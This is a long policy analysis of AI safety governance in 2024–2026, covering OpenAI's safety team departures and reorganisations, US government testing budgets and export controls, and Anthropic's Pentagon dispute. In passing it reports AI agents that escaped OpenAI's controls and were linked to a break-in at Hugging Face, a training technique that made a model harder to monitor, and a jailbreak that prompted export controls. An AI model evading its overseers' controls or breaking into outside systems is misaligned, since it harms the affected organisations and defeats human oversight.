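| July 2024 | OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness | The team continued under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | OpenAI released o1 |
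| October 2024 | Miles Brundage left; AGI Readiness closed | Partly to other teams | OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December |
| Spring 2025 | Candela left Preparedness | Several teams shared it | OpenAI rewrote its framework in April; in July it applied its High safeguards for biology to a model for the first time |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closed | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex; a watchdog said this broke California law, which OpenAI disputed |
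| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left | OpenAI merged safety with research | OpenAI slowed its training in August and released Astra in September |

Superalignment's two leaders gave very different accounts as they left. Sutskever was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. If Leike was right, OpenAI had already decided to put products ahead of safety, and his resignation was a result of that decision. He soon joined Anthropic, so his knowledge stayed in the industry.

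Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence in the company, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He thought they hadn't coordinated and were "just people sort of individually giving up". This is one of the few public turnover figures for safety staff at any developer, but there is no comparable figure for the rest of OpenAI.

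Nevertheless, a board committee formed after Leike resigned reviewed the next major model, o1. Closing Superalignment could still have done harm that no release in 2024 would reveal, because the team was working on problems expected years later. Nobody can show that Superalignment would have found a way to stop the agents that escaped OpenAI's controls in 2026, though a critic could cite them as an example of such harm.

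Preparedness was more directly connected to releases, but its changes of leader don't line up with a steady loosening of safeguards either. In April 2025, around the time Candela left, OpenAI adopted its clause about lowering safeguards in response to rivals. Three months later, it applied its High safeguards for biology for the first time, to an agent built into ChatGPT. The model's growing abilities explain that extra caution better than any change of staff. In early 2026, OpenAI filled the gap in leadership by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness.

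### How much of the work continued

Zico Kolter's trial testimony is the best evidence of what happened to the closed teams' work. He counted about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI, and Lopatto and Field report that he listed separate groups for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

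The word "some" doesn't specify how much OpenAI dropped. The total of 200 is also hard to interpret without earlier figures, because the whole company has grown quickly. If its models and products multiplied faster than its safety staff, each release might get less attention than before, even if the staff grew. Kolter's 200 isn't comparable to Kokotajlo's 16, because Kokotajlo counted only people working on one part of safety.

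### The reorganisation of July 2026

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. When he left, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams then began reporting to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

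OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", according to Gizmodo. Combining the teams could help, since safety staff might hear about a new model earlier and influence how researchers train it. But Glaese now has to weigh requests for more testing against the progress of research she also leads. Gizmodo noted the high turnover in OpenAI's safety jobs but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to speed up releases.

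Achiam resigned days before news of Heidecke's exit. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper had described much the same arrangement, so it and OpenAI disagreed mainly about whether to call this a team. No one appears to have lost their job.

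Constantin worries that no single team now assesses all of a model's risks together. For example, a model might combine hacking skill with an ability to speed up AI research in a way that neither specialist group would notice alone. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to catch such combinations, because under OpenAI's framework it receives the results for every kind of risk. Its ability to do so depends partly on how well the specialist groups prepare those results.

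The dates don't support a simple version of critics' argument linking these changes to the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dissolved Preparedness right before the incident, but if that happened at the end of July, it was about two weeks after. The first missed warnings came in May and June, before either change, so neither can explain why staff missed them. Nor can the incident directly explain Heidecke's exit, because news of the exit came out on 10 July, more than a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. Earlier problems with the same tests could have contributed to the exit.

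OpenAI's next big decision, in August, was a cautious one to keep many training and testing jobs for Astra paused until they met stricter security requirements. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising, because it had said it would update its framework with safeguards for a model at the Critical level and hadn't done so. Such an update could be missed when no team is clearly responsible for it. But OpenAI had also promised in the framework to review it at least once a year, and a review was due by April 2026, three months before the team's reported closure. If OpenAI neglected the framework, it started to do so while the team was still in place.

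### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe the breaches.

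Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

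Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To judge them, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule.

METR published its report in August, before the dismissals, so they couldn't suppress those findings, but they could affect the next investigation. The three dismissed employees said they feared that what OpenAI had told people about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may tell an evaluator less.

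OpenAI may also have lost expertise on an unresolved question. Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. *Not For Private Gain* cites a report that Astra used a technique that improved performance but made the model harder to monitor. Safety and performance might therefore have conflicted in Balesni's area of work, but no public evidence connects the reported use of this technique to the dismissals.

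Safety work at OpenAI continued after the dismissals. On 9 November, a month later, the company announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. Staff had presumably been building the tool for some time, so its launch provides little evidence of the dismissals' effect.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he accused the leading developers of racing towards self-improving AI and of "gambling with our lives". His departure differs from that of a safety reviewer because he worked on pretraining and helped to build Anthropic's models.

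His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its models' alignment, stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both were very worried, but a count of resignations would include only one of them.

Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down. He gave reasons other than the resignation, and a long essay proposing changes for the whole industry was probably already under way. The resignation may have added to the pressure, but no public account shows that it changed the essay or the training delay that followed in November.

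### New leaders and owners elsewhere

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's proposal in September. By then he no longer ran the models' development, so his support was weaker evidence of what Google would do than Kavukcuoglu's or Pichai's would have been.

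Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months late when Hassabis stepped down, so the delay doesn't show that his successor, Kavukcuoglu, was more cautious, and Nolan doesn't attribute it to safety. Google DeepMind had also revised its safety framework at least twice in 2025, so another revision would not, on its own, show that Kavukcuoglu had brought new priorities.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning and other fields. Dean said that being outside a public company would make it easier to take decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interests. Discovery Loop may become another developer of automated machine learning research, which OpenAI's framework treats as a potential route to catastrophe.

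Mark Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang in June 2025 to lead a new AI division at Meta, and Yann LeCun, the company's longtime chief AI scientist, left within months. Meta had let anyone download most of its earlier Llama models, but in 2026 it kept the weights of the new division's first model, Muse Spark, private. Wang's arrival might have contributed to this change. But Zuckerberg had the final say both before and after the reorganisation, and he had said in 2024 that Meta would stop sharing weights if its models became too dangerous. The decision may also have been commercial, because private weights make a model harder for competitors to copy.

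SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by the end of that month at least half of xAI's 12 founders had left. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the purchase didn't change who was in charge. Before the purchase, xAI had published its risk management framework in August 2025, and in January 2026 it had restricted its Grok chatbot's image tools after users made sexualised pictures of real people.

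Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. Alibaba had published no safety framework comparable to OpenAI's, so its rules before and after his departure cannot be compared. It had also kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025, while Lin was still there, so a later decision to keep a model closed would be poor evidence that his departure had changed its policy.

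### Separating causes from symptoms

Turnover figures for both safety staff and other staff would help show whether the safety departures are unusual. Fortune (2026) lists several executives outside safety who left OpenAI that year, including Bill Peebles, Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan in April, Barret Zoph in June and Fidji Simo in July. The four departures from safety and ethics that summer look less unusual beside these. But safety leaders are a small group, and losing four out of ten would be far more serious than losing four out of a hundred.

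A fair comparison would therefore use departure rates for people of similar seniority and separate resignations from dismissals. It would also account for wealth, because wealthy employees can leave for many reasons unrelated to safety. Achiam, for example, had millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and had sold others for more than $10 million, according to Lopatto and Field.

Internal records of when a team lost resources would be more useful than public announcements for judging whether its leader's departure caused the loss. If the team's computing power or testing time fell six months before the leader gave notice, the departure was probably a symptom of declining support for the team. If the fall began only after the leader left, the departure may have caused it, though a new strategy adopted at the same time could explain both the departure and the fall.

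The best evidence would come from records of individual decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. Suppose safety staff challenge 20 decisions each quarter and eight of them change. If that second number drops to two before the head of safety resigns, management had probably already stopped listening, but if it drops only after the resignation, the head of safety had probably been influencing decisions.

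The number of challenges would also need to be tracked. If staff challenged only five decisions after a colleague's dismissal, they might have become afraid to object, or there might have been less to object to. Reading the unchallenged decisions could help distinguish these explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challengers' names to be available only to an outside supervisor, so that junior employees can object without suffering for it.

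Some people leave for reasons unrelated to how the company was treating safety, such as illness, a family move or a visa problem. These departures are closer to a natural experiment. If decisions became less cautious afterwards, that would be much better evidence that losing the person was the cause. Any one developer has few such cases, so researchers would need records from several.

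## Changes of administration and the budgets of government AI testers

A change of president is closer to a natural experiment than a resignation is. American voters replaced Joe Biden's administration for reasons that had little to do with any developer's safety rules, and Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 with different views on AI. But the change affected every American developer at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and the best available evidence is a before-and-after history.

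### What Trump inherited

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The other four commitments concerned rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated content, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer. Nine more companies signed later. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

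Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the government about the training and give it the results of their safety tests.

The government also created its own tester, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to their models, including before release.

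| In place in January 2025 | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| The voluntary commitments of 2023 | Nobody formally cancelled them |
| The AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | CAISI kept them but renegotiated the terms |

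The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre's work changed less than its name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI's focus on security flaws and on evaluating both American and foreign models, and noted that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term. In 2026 the government renamed the centre again, replacing "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens with nearly the same wording as the June 2025 list reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy.

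### How far companies had kept their promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but 11 published no evidence of any of the three measures for protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and this was because of their testing agreements. The scores count only what companies disclosed, so some firms with good security may have scored zero on it.

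The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly described what those companies were already doing. The White House also set up no way to check on the companies, and none had to explain which practices it had changed because of its promise.

The scoring used evidence up to 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before Trump took office, so it is a good baseline. Until someone repeats it with evidence from 2026, outsiders have to compare developers' conduct one practice at a time.

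### Developers' conduct after the change

Safety frameworks became more common. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, within weeks of Trump revoking the order. They had promised several governments they would do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they kept that promise after one of those governments, the Biden administration, had left office.

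In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also loosened their frameworks by adding clauses about rivals. But Anthropic had adopted such a clause before the election, so the change of president can't have started the trend.

System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, better support the view that standards slipped. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Competition could explain both lapses as easily as politics could. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model family, and has added regular Risk Reports, which go to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

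The most widely noticed change was Anthropic's removal of the 2023 commitments from its web page on voluntary commitments, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in March 2025. Promises about AI-generated sexual images stayed, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025).

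Clark's claim seems largely right about testing. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic describes tests by CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR. Anthropic kept doing much of what it had promised Biden, but alongside these practices it cites the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, not the general White House commitments.

Government testing before release expanded in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By Wang and colleagues' standard, Google and Microsoft would now get credit for sharing information with the government, which would raise the number of signatories of the 2023 commitments that get credit from two to at least four. xAI isn't counted because it never signed the commitments.

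MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic now reflect Trump administration priorities. CAISI may therefore be looking for different dangers than its predecessor did in 2024.

The new agreements came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The hacking abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the government largely unprepared, according to IFP, a think tank that wants more money for CAISI. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and officials called in the heads of banks. Fear of such models may have done more to bring developers and CAISI together than any policy Trump had when he took office.

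### About ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the AI Safety Institute its first $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* reports that funding for 2026 was also $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. IFP also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings the total for each of those years to about $15 million.

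The table shows these sums alongside the budget for NIST's laboratories. The laboratory figure for 2024 is from NIST (2026), and the later ones are from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Each fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | NIST's laboratories | The AI testing centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $857.2 million | $10 million |
| 2025 | $857.2 million | About $10 million, plus half of the loan |
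| 2026 | $843.9 million | About $10 million, plus half of the loan |
| 2027, Trump's request | $729.2 million | $28 million |
| 2027, House committee's version | $725.4 million | No separate figure |

Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly in 2026, even though the agency's total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. The new total included $663 million for projects that members of Congress had picked, many of them outside the agency.

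The Trump administration's 2027 budget request would cut the laboratories' funding by 14% but more than double CAISI's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

Estimates of what CAISI needs are much higher. IFP estimates that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do all its assigned work would cost $84 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside experts.

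### A British comparison

Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million. IFP calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year.

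The Conservatives founded Britain's institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Britain and the United States both changed their governing party and renamed their tester, but neither abolished it. Their funding already differed before either election, as Britain had put £100 million into the institute's predecessor in 2023, while Congress started with $10 million.

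The comparison suggests that a tester's starting budget can outlast the government that set it, but it doesn't show how the extra British money affects safety. Both institutes test frontier models with developers' permission, and neither can forbid a release. It would be useful to give both institutes the same model, then count the flaws each one finds and the flaws the developer fixes before release.

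### Whether the tests followed the money

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its annual grant from Congress had stayed level while the number of tests grew. The loan may have paid for some of the tests.

A count of evaluations doesn't measure their depth, since one can take anywhere from an afternoon, for a standard set of questions, to weeks of specialists' work. IFP explains that to find the most a model can do, testers have to experiment with the software around it, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or the test was faulty. IFP estimates that monitoring AI progress and running evaluations properly would cost $13.7 million a year, not including the design of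 new tests. That would use nearly all of CAISI's money, so many of the 40 evaluations were probably shallower than its staff would have liked.

The public has also learned less about American models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The evaluations that Republican senator Budd (2026) praised in a letter to the White House were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The latest assessment on CAISI's website is of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. An administration that wants American companies to win customers from Chinese ones has a reason to publish the flaws of Chinese models first.

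CAISI's tests have changed at least one product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The agent was already on sale, so the fixes improved a safeguard but did not delay a release. There is no public record of a developer postponing a model because of a CAISI result, though CAISI's agreements with developers keep much of the evidence private.

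### Costless promises or other pressures

One reading of this history is that developers dropped only commitments that had placed no burden on them. Anthropic deleted a few paragraphs from a website, which changed no model. The 2023 commitments carried no penalties, and companies had scored worst on some of the promises that were expensive or awkward to keep. The compulsory reports under Biden's order did disappear, but the government had not published them, so outsiders can't judge what was lost.

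On the other reading, developers kept up burdensome practices because other people still wanted them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic wrote a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* that December to comply with it. European rules, the Seoul commitments and business customers also give developers reasons to continue these practices. xAI supports this reading because it published a risk framework and accepted government testing without having promised Biden anything.

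Each reading can be true of different practices. A fair test would be a practice that burdens developers and that neither the law nor customers require. System cards in the United States came close to meeting that description for most of 2025, because Biden's order was no longer in force and California's law had not taken effect. During that period, the report on Gemini came late and GPT-4.1 had none. These two lapses are weak evidence that voluntary reporting is less reliable when a developer is in a hurry.

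Testing by CAISI is also voluntary, and it grew. But it may not burden developers much, because they get free help from specialists and can release the model whatever CAISI finds. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which it would be less likely to do if it expected the tests to hinder it. The growth in testing is therefore good evidence that developers will cooperate with a government they don't need to fear, but weaker evidence that they would accept an unwelcome result.

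### Several policies under one president

Policy continued to change considerably after the new administration took office in January 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The only reason quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) is a wish to go in a different direction. Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

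In early June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to other reports, officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. An executive order that month assigned the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Budd supported a role for the security agencies but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. CAISI still published at least one more assessment, of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

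In the autumn the White House also asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics fear the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, in which case a larger budget would be weak evidence of better oversight.

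Trump's public position shifted as well. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that some companies already did part of this or had promised to. OpenAI's safety committee is one example.

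The accord has the same main weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", but his administration hasn't explained how it will check whether companies comply. The accord does address boards directly, which could matter if the auditor's reports reach directors without passing through management.

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord was signed, so the accord can't have required this. The prospect of a White House meeting might have encouraged OpenAI to be careful, but it had plenty of other reasons after the break-in at Hugging Face that summer.

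A week later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to deliver its analysis, so the analysis is due around the beginning of February 2027.

### What the midterm elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. Trump remains president until January 2029, so his administration will still choose CAISI's director, decide whether CAISI publishes its findings, and negotiate with developers.

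Congress has more power over money. It can give CAISI the $28 million that Trump requested, or the much larger sums that IFP and Obernolte recommend. It can also attach conditions, such as a duty to publish. But spending bills need the president's signature unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override his veto, and CAISI would need time to turn a budget increase into trained staff and finished tests.

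Congress could also make the centre harder to rename or close by writing it into law. Successive administrations have chosen to have CAISI, but no law requires them to. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the new Congress would have to start again. A Republican wrote the bill and a Republican-led committee approved it, so the idea doesn't depend on the Democrats' victory.

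The quickest effect may come from investigations, which don't need the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees led by Democrats could demand CAISI's unpublished test results, ask former directors why they left, and question developers about what they did with the findings. If a developer received a worrying result and released the model anyway, or quietly held it back, subpoenaed documents could provide the first public evidence.

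## Government orders, contracts and ownership

In June 2026 the Trump administration publicly forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models. The effect of voluntary tests on releases is less visible, and Congress may need subpoenas to find out what it was.

Governments have four main ways to influence a particular developer. They can refuse to buy from it, control what it releases or exports, make it legally responsible for harm, or own part of it. Any of these can make a developer more or less cautious, depending on what officials want.

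### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to show advanced models to the government before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), officials would have up to 30 days to review a model, mainly for hacking abilities and other threats to national security. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump had delayed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

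Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and the department's action as a ban on foreigners using it. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which were foreign. The models became available again on 1 July.

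This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to the legal publication Lawfare. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that this covers a chatbot, because a model's dangerous answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count as an export. A rule that listed model weights would have been a firmer legal basis, but Trump's own administration had rescinded it in 2025. The department lifted the controls after 19 days, which left the legal question open.

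This is one of the clearest cases of an outsider changing a release decision. Anthropic had chosen to release the models, and it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls, according to Fortune (2026). It evidently would not have withdrawn the models on its own. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained are weaker evidence of this kind of influence, because management didn't resist them.

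It is less clear that officials acted for safety reasons. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, may therefore have helped reverse a release it had no vote on.

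A jailbreak in a model with strong hacking abilities is a real danger. But Just Security, another legal publication, said it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon was the reason. If Anthropic used the 19 days to fix the flaw, the public got a safer model, though any gain in safety was incidental if officials mainly wanted to punish the company.

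### Licensing without a licence

OpenAI limited a release without a formal order. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A rival had just lost its newest models for two weeks, so OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously. Officials appear to have made this release more cautious too, although OpenAI might have chosen some limits of its own.

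By October 2026, another Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also considers the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security explains that the executive order could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress. Developers comply anyway because the government has shown it can stop them by other means.

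Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complained that the order against Fable followed even less process than the voluntary framework.

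The government may have intervened in more than these two cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, occasionally slows unreleased models. He doesn't name the models or their developers.

An informal system is faster, because officials can act within days of a jailbreak report, while a new law could take years. But a developer that doesn't know the standard can't design its tests to meet it, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rival developers equally. A company might then put more effort into staying friendly with officials than into making a model safer.

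### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The earlier dispute began when the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic let the military use Claude but wanted two exceptions. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes these as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The exceptions are safety decisions because they limit a model's use to prevent possible harm.

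Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of an appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Hegseth directs that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
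| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in California rules against the government |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
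| By late October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government had never applied this label to an American company, according to the R Street Institute. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and so did not affect most customers.

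The two courts considered different legal powers. The judge in California found the government's action illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington considered a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

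Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that the model wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised. Any developer that keeps control of its model's safeguards can change what the model refuses to do, so under this reasoning, keeping that control could count against it as a military supplier.

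Anthropic kept its limits against the Pentagon's wishes. The direct cost was modest, since its 2025 agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, or about 4% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But the company risked losing much more business from defence contractors and nervous customers. Its decision is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious commercial risk to keep a restriction than the six-week training delay is.

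On the day of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind. No public evidence connects the change to the meeting, and it would have been an odd concession to Hegseth because his demand concerned how the military could use Claude.

Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented the uses it objected to, because a government that can buy from several developers needs only one to accept its terms. Fortune reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models.

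### Political risks in Anthropic's prospectus

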